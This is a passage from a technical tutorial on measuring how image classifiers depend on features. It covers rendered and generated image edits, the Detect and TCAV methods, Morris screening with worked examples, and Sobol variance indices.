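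A network may respond differently to renderings and photographs. To check, the researchers furnished a real room to match a rendered one. For each object, they chose five renderings that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, then photographed the same arrangements in the real room. The network was either right on both versions or wrong on both 85% of the time. Because half of the renderings were errors, unrelated results would have agreed only about 50% of the time. The renderings therefore helped predict how the network would do on photographs. Agreement tended to be lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to reproduce.

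The network often failed to recognise some of the 3D models even on a plain white background. It recognised the bowl 17.5% of the time and the mug 13.4%, compared with 84% and 42% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes. An analyst should check this baseline before changing any feature. If the network rarely recognises an object in a plain scene, we learn little from a further drop in accuracy, and the change in the logit is a better measure.

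*PUG* (2023) describes several sets of scenes made with Unreal Engine, software for video games. One set contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. If a network recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum, and everything else is the same, the background must be the cause. Each image took about a second to render on one graphics processor, and 64 processors rendered the set in about an hour.

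A full grid quickly becomes too large. Another *PUG* set has 724 objects and more settings, including light and two kinds of orientation. It varies only one setting at a time, which kept it to 88,328 images. Every combination would have required about 6.6 billion images, or more than three years of rendering on 64 processors. But changing one setting at a time misses interactions between settings, so random combinations are usually better for a global analysis. At one second per image, one processor could render 5,000 of them in less than an hour and a half.

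On this second set, a ResNet-50 with 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet photographs scored 35.7% across sizes, 29.5% across backgrounds and 13.6% across light levels. These scores don't measure how much the network relies on each feature, because they also include any general difficulty with rendered objects and depend on how extreme the light levels were. Comparisons between networks are safer because all of them were tested on the same images. A vision transformer scored slightly higher than a Swin network on ImageNet (84.3% against 83.6%) but lower on every setting.

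### Editing with a generative model

Rendering needs a 3D model of every object, and good ones are hard to find for faces or skin lesions. A generative model instead learns from example images how to make new ones. Its generator turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into an image, so an analyst can change the image by changing the code. However, the numbers aren't labeled with the features they affect.

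Early studies used labels to find the right change. Emily Denton and colleagues did so for faces in 2019, according to a summary in Paul and Burlina (2021), in *Adaptation and Generalization for Unknown Sensitive Factors of Variations*. They trained a linear classifier on the latent codes of labelled images, for each attribute they wanted to change. The direction $d$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary then gives the edit

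$$z' = z + \alpha d$$

where $z$ is the original code and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The edited face is a counterfactual, an image of the same face with one attribute changed, and the analyst compares the network's outputs for the two.

To find features that nobody had labelled, Paul and Burlina used InfoStyleGAN, an image generator with ten extra settings. During training, a second network had to recover these settings from the finished image, which encouraged the generator to give each one a visible effect. They then looked at the images to see what each setting controlled. For traffic signs, one setting appeared to control size and another lighting. For faces, some settings seemed to correspond to lighting and skin colour, though changing one also affected other attributes.

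To measure sensitivity, they divided the range of each setting into ten parts and subtracted the classifier's lowest accuracy in any part from its highest. The traffic sign classifier had an overall accuracy of 98.5% on real images. They also computed the gap on real images, which they sorted by measured sign area and brightness:

| | Gap on generated images | Gap on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Sign size | 22.9 points | 3.3 points |
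| Lighting | 18.5 points | 2.1 points |

The gaps on generated images are seven to nine times as large. One likely reason is that the researchers sampled the settings evenly, so extreme sizes and light levels were as common as ordinary ones. The generator may also draw extreme cases badly. Retraining the classifier on extra generated images reduced the lighting gap to 2.8 points on generated images but raised it to 3.3 points on real ones. In this case, then, a setting that appears to control lighting was a poor substitute for measured brightness.

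Paul and Burlina also note that such settings tend to affect the whole image. In a street scene with many cars, there may be no setting that changes the colour of just one. Recent image generators that follow instructions can make local edits, such as the recoloured cars in the tests by Mozumder and colleagues. But *PUG* warned in 2023 that generative models often ignored parts of an instruction, so each edited image needs checking.

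### Detect

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, the most complete recent method of this kind, which is designed to find spurious features automatically. Detect uses StyleGAN, an image generator made of two networks. The first turns the random code into an intermediate code. The second draws the image, and each of its layers converts the intermediate code into its own settings, called style channels. Channels in early layers mostly affect shape and pose, and those in later layers affect texture and lighting. The version in the study has 9,088 channels.

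Detect changes style channels because they are less entangled than the intermediate code, so changing one channel is less likely to alter several attributes at once. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) defines disentanglement as the degree to which each number controls at most one attribute. On its scale, which runs up to 1, the style channels score 0.75 and the intermediate code 0.54. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) found that style channels also scored highest in the next version of the generator, StyleGAN3. A score of 0.75 is still well short of 1, and a channel that removes glasses may also change the eyebrows.

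The method has five steps:

1. Generate an image from a random code and record the classifier's logit for the target class.
2. Score every channel by how strongly the logit responds to it.
3. Keep the 15 highest-scoring channels in each early and middle layer, and the top 5 in each of the finest layers.
4. Move each of these channels by a fixed step in the direction that should lower the logit, and keep those that change the logit by more than 40%.
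5. Ask a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, whether the edit changed the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. The model sees the original, the edited image and a map of the differences, and a majority vote over several images decides.

Chen and colleagues compared three scores for the second step. The simplest is the gradient of the logit with respect to each channel, which one backward pass through the classifier and the generator provides. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over ten copies of the settings with random noise added. The third score needs no gradients. It shifts channel $c$ by a small amount $\Delta$ and measures the change directly:

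$$\alpha_c = \frac{f(G(s+\Delta e_c)) - f(G(s))}{\Delta}$$

The generator $G$ is the feature-to-image function here, $s$ contains the style channels, and $e_c$ is a list with 1 for channel $c$ and 0 for all others.

| Screening score | Average drop in logit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51 | 5.5 seconds |
| SmoothGrad | 0.58 | 5.8 seconds |
| Direct change | 0.06 | 139.5 seconds |

The direct method is slow because it runs the classifier once for each of the 9,088 channels. Its poor result is surprising, since its values should nearly equal the gradient when $\Delta$ is small enough. The size of the shift may have been the problem. The drops varied widely between images, so SmoothGrad's small advantage over the plain gradient could be due to chance.

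Chen and colleagues define a spurious feature in two parts. Changing the feature must never alter the correct label, and there must be at least one pair of images $x$ and $x'$, differing only in that feature, for which

$$|f(x') - f(x)| > \tau$$

In the experiments, $\tau$ is 40% of the size of the original logit. Repainting the truck lowered its logit from 6 to 3. That change exceeds the threshold of 2.4, so colour counts as spurious. If the logit starts at 0.2 instead, a change of just over 0.08 is enough. The threshold therefore identifies features that may be spurious, and can do so from a single pair of images, but it doesn't rank them by how much the network relies on each one.

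The main test compared two networks that detect glasses in photographs of faces. One was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with all its layers trained for the task. The other was SWAG, a vision transformer that kept its earlier training fixed and learned only a new final part. Both were over 99% accurate, but Detect found clear differences:

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
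| Influential edits that changed the glasses | 329 | 55 |
| Influential edits that changed something irrelevant | 86 | 113 |
| Relevant share of influential channels | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The tests found sensitivities that accuracy figures alone would not have revealed. The irrelevant features that affected the ResNet included the style of the frames, eyebrow height and clothing. SWAG responded more to face width, lighting and exposure. In a separate test, the car detector YOLOv8 was sensitive to colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint.

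The two networks differed in training as well as architecture, so their results don't show that transformers rely on spurious features more than convolutional networks do. Chen and colleagues suspect that SWAG's fixed layers prevented it from adapting to the task. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require testing a fully trained transformer and a convolutional network with fixed layers.

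The labels in the fifth step are another source of error. The researchers checked several vision-language models against answers from 69 people and chose one that agreed well with them. They do not expect general models to judge medical images or closely related species reliably, so they left this step out for dog breeds. They also count an edit as relevant if it clearly changes the glasses, even if it slightly changes something else, which could hide some spurious effects.

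Chen and colleagues then retrained the last layer of the ResNet on a mixture of original photographs and edited images. The network's accuracy on new edited images near the decision boundary rose from 93.5% to 100%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 99.7%. But the new images came from the same generator, and the traffic sign results show that such an improvement may not carry over to real images.

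Detect varies one channel at a time, so it does not measure interactions. But an analyst who has found channels with clear names could vary several together and compute the indices in the later sections. The larger difficulty is obtaining the generator. The researchers started from existing StyleGAN models and trained them further on a few thousand images for each task. Editing a real photograph would also require finding generator settings that reproduce it.

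### Moving along a concept direction

All the methods so far make a new picture, but an analyst can also change the values inside the network without editing any image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced the best-known method of this type, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the analyst runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network up to a chosen layer and records the layer's activations, which are the values it produces. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and uses the unit vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the direction of "striped". Denton and colleagues found their face attributes in the same way, but in the code of a generator instead of the network under test.

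Write the network as $f(x) = g(a(x))$, where $a(x)$ contains the activations and $g$ is the rest of the network, up to the logit for "zebra". The sensitivity of an image to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{g(a(x)+\epsilon v)-g(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g(a(x))\cdot v$$

$S$ is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move towards "striped". Suppose a layer has only two activations, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a gradient of $(3, -1)$ for one zebra image. Then $S = 3 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 1$, so a small step along $v$ raises the logit.

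The TCAV score is the fraction of images in the class for which $S$ is positive. Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, even if the network does not represent the concept. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and rejects the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

TCAV's inventors tested it in the caption experiment from the previous section, using networks trained on photographs with captions, some of them wrong. To find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cucumbers, both the TCAV score for the picture and the accuracy without captions were higher in networks trained with more wrong captions.

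One weakness is that the score ignores the size of the effect. A second zebra with a gradient of $(0.3, -0.1)$ would have $S = 0.1$, a tenth of the first zebra's, but both count equally. *Best of both worlds* (2021) adds that even a large $S$ does not show how much the concept contributed to the decision. This is because a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found three more problems. They used Elements, a set of artificial images with adjustable colour, shape, texture and position, so they could control which features were relevant:

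- Layers can disagree. In one network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ImageNet, but partial disagreement was common.
- A direction can contain more than its name suggests. When triangles were the only red shapes in the training images, "red" received a high score for the class "striped triangles". The network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, so it probably did not use red at all.
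- A direction can depend on location. If the examples all have stripes on the left, the result is a direction for "stripes on the left".

The choice of comparison pictures also matters. For concepts in skin cancer images, the linear classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate with random comparison pictures, and 60 to 75% with pictures that lacked the concept. A direction from a classifier with 50% accuracy is meaningless. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking whether related concepts have similar directions, and plotting which parts of the image a direction depends on. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) proposes a different way to compute directions that typically makes them more consistent between layers.

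The chain rule explains why a direction can mislead where an edited image would not. If a feature-to-image function is available, a small change in the setting $s$ has the effect

$$\frac{dh}{ds} = \nabla g(a)\cdot\frac{da}{ds}$$

where $da/ds$ is how the activations really change when the image does. TCAV uses $v$ in its place. If the direction for "red" also points towards "triangle", the two differ, and the result includes some of the network's response to triangles. Someone who can repaint the shapes can simply check whether the logit changes. Concept directions are most useful when nobody can make the edit, as with many signs of disease. In a test on a network that grades diabetic eye damage, TCAV found that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate cases also influenced the "mild" grade. This fitted the network's habit of grading mild cases as moderate.

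### Choosing a method

The simplest method that changes only the intended feature is usually best, and a single analysis can use several methods. For example, an analyst might change a truck's color with a hue formula and its position with a renderer. With any method, the analyst needs to test the edited images for unintended changes, as a later section describes.

| Method | Suitable features | Requirements | Cost | Typical failure |
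|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing regions | Presence of an object, a part or the background | An outline or superpixels | One network run per image | The hole itself affects the prediction |
| Direct transformation | Brightness, hue, blur, rotation | A formula, and a mask for local changes | Very low | Side effects such as lost highlights, empty corners or seams |
| Rendered scene | Position, pose, size, lighting, texture, background | 3D models of the objects | About a second per image, plus the work of building scenes | The network responds differently to photographs |
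| Generative model | Attributes of faces and other things that are hard to model in 3D | A generator for the right kind of image | Seconds per image, plus any training | Other features change too |
| Concept direction | Anything with example pictures, including features nobody can edit | Access to the network's activations | Low, but with many repeated runs | The direction mixes several concepts |

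## Ranking features with few runs of the network

A renderer can easily give an analyst more adjustable features than they can analyze fully. A truck scene might have ten: paint, position, three angles of rotation, size, two lamps, background and camera distance. The Morris method uses few runs of the network to find the features that hardly affect the output, so that the analyst can drop them, and to rank the others roughly. The statistician Max Morris introduced it in 1991 in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, for simulations with many inputs. It changes one feature at a time, but from many starting points instead of one.

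### Paths of single steps

The method collects elementary effects. An elementary effect is the change in output per unit step in one feature, from one starting point:

$$d_i(s) = \frac{h(s_1,\dots,s_i+\Delta,\dots,s_k)-h(s)}{\Delta}$$

Here $s$ is the list of $k$ settings and $\Delta$ is the step. The procedure is as follows:

1. Rescale each feature's range to run from 0 to 1, and pick a few evenly spaced levels. Four is a common number, which gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
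2. Choose the step. With four levels the usual choice is 2/3, because every level then has exactly one partner within the range: 0 goes with 2/3, and 1/3 with 1.
3. Draw a random level for every feature, make the image and run the network.
4. Move one feature to its partner level, run the network again, and divide the change in output by the step (counted as negative if the feature moved down).
5. Leave that feature at its new level and move another, in random order, until each has moved once. This completes one path.
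6. Repeat from new random starting points until there are $r$ paths.

Consecutive steps in a path share an image, so a path through $k$ features needs only $k+1$ images, and $r$ paths take $r(k+1)$ runs of the network. With ten features, 20 paths take 220 runs and give 200 elementary effects. Using two new images for each effect would take 400 runs. The sampling scheme for Sobol indices, with 1,000 base samples, would take 12,000.

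Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, give 10 to 50 as the typical number of paths. They also suggest generating 500 to 1,000 candidate paths and keeping the few that lie furthest apart. This covers the space of settings better without extra network runs, because the paths are chosen before any images are made.

Hue is circular, so levels 0 and 1 are the same colour if the range covers the whole wheel. Backgrounds have no natural order, so a step only switches from one to another, and the sign of its effect has no meaning. If the analyst edits photographs instead of rendering scenes, it makes sense to use a different photograph for each path, because this keeps the ranking from depending on a single picture without adding runs.

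Faulty edited images are easy to handle with a rule from *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of software that simulates human physiology. The study used seven inputs, four levels and 20 paths, for 160 runs in each set, and counted an elementary effect only if the runs on both sides of the step were free of error flags. Under this rule, one bad image in the middle of a path removes two elementary effects, and the rest of the path remains usable.

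Using many starting points instead of one can change the ranking a great deal. In a conference paper in *Sensitivity Analysis of Model Output* (Hanson and Hemez, 2005), Alison Tomlin compares two rankings of the reactions in a model of pollution from flames. One came from raising each reaction rate by 10% from its standard value, and the other from the Morris method with ten paths. A reaction that ranked 69th by the first method ranked 3rd by the second. For a flame with less fuel, the 10% changes had no detectable effect, so they gave no ranking.

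That third place may be partly due to chance. When Tomlin varied all the reaction rates at random, the same reaction's rate had a correlation of only 0.04 with the output, compared with 0.79 for the top-ranked reaction. The correlation can be weak despite a real effect if the output rises and then falls as the rate increases, but chance can also easily affect a ranking based on ten paths.

### Three summaries of the elementary effects

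After $r$ paths, each feature has $r$ elementary effects. The analyst reduces them to three numbers:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} d_i^{(j)}, \qquad \mu_i^* = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \left|d_i^{(j)}\right|, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{r-1}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(d_i^{(j)}-\mu_i\right)^2}$$

The first is the plain mean, the second (pronounced "mu star") is the mean of the absolute values, and the third is the standard deviation. Morris originally used the plain mean and the standard deviation.

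The plain mean $\mu$ understates the influence of a feature that sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. Suppose a classifier does badly on very dark and very bright images, so that its logit is 0 at brightness levels 0 and 1, and 1 at levels 1/3 and 2/3. Moving from 0 to 2/3 has an elementary effect of 1.5, and moving from 1/3 to 1 has one of −1.5. These average to 0, so brightness looks harmless according to $\mu$. But $\mu^*$ is 1.5, because it takes absolute values before averaging. Taking the absolute value after averaging would still give 0.

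A careful reader of Morris's original measures would notice that brightness has a large $\sigma$ despite its small mean. Campolongo and colleagues replaced the mean with $\mu^*$ because comparing the mean and $\sigma$ for every input becomes unwieldy with many inputs and several outputs. On a standard test function with 12 inputs, most inputs had means of zero because their positive and negative effects cancelled, but $\mu^*$ ranked them well from only 130 runs.

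The plain mean $\mu$ is also worth reporting, since it needs no extra runs of the network and keeps the sign that $\mu^*$ discards. If $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ are both large and equal in magnitude, the feature always pushes the output in the same direction. If $\mu^*$ is large and $\mu$ is near zero, the direction depends on the feature's starting value or on the other features.

Rescaling the ranges in the first step also keeps the ranking from depending on units. Without it, the effect of rotation would be 57 times as large per radian as per degree. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026), a study of energy policy, avoids this problem by scaling each elementary effect with the standard deviations of the input and the output. With either method, the ranking still depends on the chosen ranges. In the earlier example $h = 2c + p$, doubling the range of position raises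 its $\mu^*$ from 2 to 4, the same as colour's.

### A worked example

Take a network and a feature-to-image function that together give

$$h = 2c + 3cp$$

where colour $c$ and position $p$ both run from 0 to 1. Two paths on the four-level grid might look like this:

| Path | Move | $c$ | $p$ | $h$ | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| 1 | Change colour | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 3 for colour |
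| 1 | Change position | 2/3 | 1 | 3.33 | 2 for position |
| 2 | Start | 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 | |
| 2 | Change position | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1 for position |
| 2 | Change colour | 1 | 2/3 | 4 | 4 for colour |

After these six runs, $\mu^*$ is 3.5 for colour and 1.5 for position.

The formula shows what a large number of paths would give. A step in colour has the effect $2 + 3p$, whatever the starting colour, and a step in position has the effect $3c$. If the settings are uniform between 0 and 1, these effects average 3.5 and 1.5, which the two paths happened to match exactly. Neither effect is ever negative, so $\mu$ equals $\mu^*$. A uniform variable between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, and both effects multiply it by 3, so $\sigma$ is about 0.87 for both features. On the four-level grid, $\sigma$ is about 1.12, which is higher because half of its levels are at the extremes, 0 and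 1.

Colour therefore matters more than position, and the effect of each varies. *Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025) gives rough thresholds for the ratio $\sigma/\mu^*$. Up to 0.1, the output depends almost linearly on the input. Between 0.1 and 1, increasing the input moves the output mostly in one direction. From 1 upwards, the input interacts strongly with other inputs, or its effect changes direction strongly. With $\sigma$ at 0.87 for both features, the ratio is 0.25 for colour and 0.58 for position, which correctly puts both in the middle range.

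The standard deviation also helps determine how many paths are enough. Since the paths are independent, the standard error of a mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{r}$. With 20 paths on the four-level grid, that is $1.12/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.25, for both features. This is small enough to rank colour and position, whose means differ by 2, but 20 paths could not reliably rank two features whose means differed by 0.2.

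### Why sigma cannot identify an interaction

Now suppose that position has no effect and colour has a curved one:

$$h = 2c + 1.5c^2$$

Over a very small step, the effect of colour is $2 + 3c$, which has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. These values are the same as in the previous example, although colour has nothing to interact with here. A positive $\sigma$ therefore shows that a feature's effect varies, but the effect may vary with the feature's own level or with the levels of the other features.

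*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) and *Morris Sensitivity Analysis*, a documentation page for the machine learning toolkit InterpretML, both state that the Morris method cannot distinguish between these causes. This is true of its summary numbers, but the individual elementary effects can show whether other features are involved. On the four-level grid, colour can move only between 0 and 2/3 or between 1/3 and 1. With the curved formula, the first move always has an effect of 3 and the second an effect of 4. With the formula that contains an interaction, the same move has an effect anywhere from 2 to 5, depending on position. An analyst can therefore group the recorded effects by move, without running the network again. If the effects vary within one move, the other features must be responsible.

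Twenty paths give only about ten effects for each move, which is enough to notice a strong interaction but not to measure its size or identify the other feature involved. If each path uses a different photograph, the effects of a move also vary because the photographs differ.

### MoSIP and the comparison of ResNet with VGG

Screening takes even fewer runs if the analyst changes all the inputs in a group in one step and records the absolute change in the output. Some inputs may go up while others go down, so the step has no single direction and the plain mean makes little sense, but $\mu^*$ still works. Campolongo and colleagues tested this with nine inputs in three groups. When one group contained all the influential inputs, it stood out clearly. When each group contained a mixture, $\mu^*$ correctly showed that the groups were of similar importance but put the second and third in the wrong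 order.

An input partition groups an image's pixels into components. *Beyond Pixels* combines Morris screening with input partitioning in a method named MoSIP, in which each step changes a whole component. With ten components, a path takes ten steps, whereas pixel-level screening, such as the SensX method of Aggarwal and colleagues, needs a step for every pixel value.

*Beyond Pixels* reports experiments on Biased-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with deliberate correlations between the digit and other features such as colour, and on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Based on these experiments, the paper claims that ResNet convolutional networks, which have shortcuts around groups of layers, make more use of non-linearities and feature interactions than VGG convolutional networks, which are plain stacks of layers. It also claims that ResNet does not extract fundamentally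 more relevant features than VGG.

Elementary effects can support part of the first half of the claim. If ResNet uses more non-linearities or interactions, its elementary effects should vary more from one starting point to another, which would raise $\sigma$. The comparison has to use $\sigma/\mu^*$, because doubling a network's logits also doubles $\sigma$. A higher ratio would show that non-linearities or interactions had increased, but not that both had, as the claim requires.

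The ambiguity disappears if the analyst only keeps or removes each component. A component with two states can only switch between them, so any variation in its effect on a given image must come from the other components. A higher $\sigma$ on the same image is then evidence of interactions, but it provides no evidence about curved responses to a single component.

The choice of output could also produce the difference. Take two classifiers with two classes and two components, $a$ and $b$, each either present (1) or absent (0). The first has the logit $a + b$ and the second $4a + 4b$. Neither logit contains an interaction, and both classifiers choose the same label whenever a component is present. But if the analyst tracks probabilities, the results look very different:

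| | Effect of $a$ without $b$ | Effect of $a$ with $b$ | $\sigma/\mu^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit $a+b$ | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Logit $4a+4b$ | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The second classifier appears to rely heavily on interactions only because it is more confident and probabilities change little near 1. A comparison of ResNet with VGG is therefore more convincing if it uses logits.

The second half of the claim is harder to support. For a given partition, $\mu^*$ shows which components affect the output most, so similar values would mean that both networks rely on the same parts of the image. The networks may still extract different features from those parts, since removing a truck removes both its colour and its outline. The word "relevant" is also a problem, because $\mu^*$ measures influence on the output, and a spurious feature can have as much influence as a legitimate one.

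The mean dimension gives some independent support for the idea that architectures differ in their use of interactions. This measure, described earlier, is 1 for any function without interactions, however curved, so it avoids the ambiguity of $\sigma$. Hahn (2022), in *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models*, used it to compare LeNet, ResNet and DenseNet, though not VGG. The CIFAR-10 tests by Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo gave different values for these three kinds of network, but the values also rose with depth among ResNets. Depth alone can thus change the amount of interaction, so comparing a deep ResNet with a shallower VGG would mix the effects of depth and shortcuts. To attribute a difference to the architecture, researchers would need networks of similar depth and accuracy, with several trained copies of each.

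### When screening is enough

Screening is enough if the analyst only needs to know which features are influential or which ones to hold fixed, and the gaps in $\mu^*$ are much larger than the standard errors. Campolongo and colleagues used it this way on a model of sulphur chemistry in the atmosphere, which had 56 inputs and took one to five minutes per run. Ten paths took 570 runs. To check the result, they split the inputs into two groups, the 14 least influential and the other 42, and measured how much of the output variance each group explained. The 14 inputs together explained less than 1% of the variance in each of the five outputs. The same check suits image features, and it needs few runs of the network because it varies only two groups.

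A feature can seem unimportant if it affects the output only in rare conditions. Suppose that size affects a network's output against only one of 64 backgrounds. Each path tests size against a single background, so 20 paths have a 73% chance of never testing it against that one. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an adaptive version of the method that takes more samples for the inputs that seem unimportant, to reduce the risk of dropping an influential one. This would help with moderately rare effects. In this example, though, even 100 paths would miss the effect about a fifth of the time, so an analyst who suspects that a particular combination matters should test it directly.

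Screening values are not proportional to shares of the variance, so an analyst who needs percentages has to compute Sobol indices, which the next section covers. For $h = 2c + p$ with equal ranges, $\mu^*$ is twice as large for colour $c$ as for position $p$, but colour accounts for four times as much of the variance. In one of the group tests by Campolongo and colleagues, the top group's $\mu^*$ was about 7.5 times the second's, while its total Sobol index was about 100 times as large. Sobol indices are also the better choice when the size of an interaction matters.

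Morris screening usually comes first, followed by a Sobol analysis of the remaining features. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025), a study of blood cell production, started with Morris because the model had so many inputs, and describes a Sobol analysis of the reduced set as the common next step. For an image classifier with 40 features, screening with 20 paths takes 820 runs. If four features remain, Sobol indices with 1,000 base samples take another 6,000 runs, compared with 42,000 for all 40 features. At one second per rendered image, the two steps together take just under two hours, while a Sobol analysis of all 40 features takes almost twelve. Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni (2009), in *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties*, propose a related design in which the screening runs can also provide the variance shares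 if there are enough of them.

Skipping screening is simpler when there are only three or four features and the feature-to-image function is fast. Screening saves the most effort when each image takes a lot of work to make, as when someone has to set up a lamp and take a photograph. Twenty paths through two features need 60 photographs, fewer than the 100 that Bahr and colleagues took of the car emblems, although those 100 also yielded variance shares.

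## Dividing the variation in predictions among features

Screening identifies the features that matter, but an engineer may also want to know how much of the variation in a network's output comes from colour, how much from position, and how much from the two acting together. Sobol indices, which Ilya Sobol introduced in the early 1990s, express these amounts as shares of the output's variance. The analyst varies all the features at random over their ranges, measures the variance of the output, and divides it into parts for each feature alone, each pair, each set of three, and so on. If the features vary independently, the shares add up to 100%. A later section covers features that vary together.

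### Splitting the variance

Take two features, colour $c$ and position $p$, that vary independently. We can write any output that depends on them as a sum of four terms:

$$h(c,p) = h_0 + h_c(c) + h_p(p) + h_{cp}(c,p)$$

The constant $h_0$ is the mean output over all settings. The term $h_c$ is the mean output over all positions for a fixed colour, minus $h_0$. Similarly, $h_p$ is the mean output over all colours for a fixed position, minus $h_0$. The interaction $h_{cp}$ is what remains after subtracting the other three terms from the output.

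These terms are uncorrelated. The terms $h_c$ and $h_p$ both average to zero and depend on independent features, so their product also averages to zero. The interaction averages to zero over all positions at any fixed colour, so its product with $h_c$ does too, and the same holds for $h_p$. The variances therefore add up with nothing left over:

$$V = V_c + V_p + V_{cp}$$

For an example, return to the function $h = 2c + 3cp$, with both features uniform between 0 and 1. The mean output is 1.75. At a fixed colour, position averages 1/2, so the output averages $3.5c$. At a fixed position, it averages $1 + 1.5p$. Subtracting the mean gives

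$$h_c = 3.5\left(c-\tfrac12\right),\qquad h_p = 1.5\left(p-\tfrac12\right),\qquad h_{cp} = 3\left(c-\tfrac12\right)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Each feature has a variance of 1/12, which leads to these shares:

| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | $3.5^2/12 = 1.021$ | 0.80 |
| Position alone | $1.5^2/12 = 0.188$ | 0.15 |
| Interaction | $3^2/144 = 0.063$ | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.271 | 1 |

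For this function, colour's Morris score is a little over twice position's, but its share of the variance is more than five times position's, because variance depends on squared effects.

The features' ranges also affect how strongly they seem to interact. The interaction's share is small here, despite the term $3cp$, because both features are positive. Increasing colour therefore raises the output at every position, and the decomposition counts that common effect entirely in colour's share. If both features run from −1 to 1 instead, colour accounts for 57% of the variation in the same formula, position for none and the interaction for 43%.

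The sum has one term for each feature and one for each combination of features. Three features give 7 terms, and ten give 1,023, including 45 for pairs.

### First-order and total indices

The first-order Sobol index of a feature is the share of the output variance that it explains alone:

$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{V} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[h \mid s_i]\right)}{V}$$

Here $E[h \mid s_i]$ is the average output when feature $i$ has the setting $s_i$ and the others vary. In *sensobol*, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) illustrate $V_i$ with a plot of the output against feature $i$, cut into narrow vertical bins. The variance of the bins' average outputs is approximately $V_i$.

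If the average output is the same at every value of a feature, the feature's first-order index is zero, but the feature may still affect the output. For example, suppose $h = c \times p$, where colour $c$ and position $p$ both range from −1 to 1. The output averages zero at every colour and every position, so both first-order indices are zero and the interaction explains all of the variance.

The total Sobol index reveals such a feature because it includes all the interactions that the feature takes part in:

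$$T_i = S_i + \sum_{j\neq i} S_{ij} + \dots = \frac{E\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(h \mid s_{\sim i}\right)\right]}{V}$$

The symbol $s_{\sim i}$ stands for the settings of all the other features. The last expression is the share of the variance that remains, on average, after fixing all features except $i$. For $h = 2c + 3cp$, the total index is 0.85 for colour and 0.20 for position. The sum, 1.05, exceeds 1 because both indices include the interaction.

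Which index to use depends on the decision. A factory that can hold one condition steady can expect the largest reduction in variance from controlling the feature with the highest first-order index, which measures that reduction. The total index is used to decide whether to leave a feature out of the analysis, because only a total index near zero shows that the feature hardly matters over the chosen ranges.

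People often think of several settings as one feature, such as the horizontal and vertical settings of position, or the hue, saturation and lightness of paint. An analyst can compute one index for such a group. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, defines a group's total index as the sum of the shares of all parts that involve at least one of its members. This is at most the sum of the members' total indices, because that sum counts interactions within the group more than once. Kharyuk and colleagues grouped settings when they edited photographs in several ways at once. For an edit that blurred an ellipse, they computed one index for the ellipse's five settings (an angle, two lengths and two coordinates).

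### Estimating the indices

Applying the definition of the first-order index directly would take a great many images. With 1,000 colours and 1,000 random combinations of the other features for each colour, an analyst would need a million images for colour alone. The usual scheme compares pairs of images instead:

1. Draw $N$ random combinations of settings. Write them as the rows of a matrix $A$, with one column for each of the $k$ features.
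2. Draw another $N$ combinations independently and write them as a matrix $B$.
3. For each feature $i$, copy $A$ but take column $i$ from $B$. Call the result $A_B^{(i)}$.
4. Make an image from every row of every matrix and run the network on it.

$A$ and $B$ take $N$ runs each, and so does each of the $k$ mixed matrices. The total is $N(k+2)$.

One row of each matrix might look like this for $h = 2c + 3cp$:

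| Matrix | $c$ | $p$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| $B$ | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.61 |
| $A$ with colour from $B$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.42 |
| $A$ with position from $B$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

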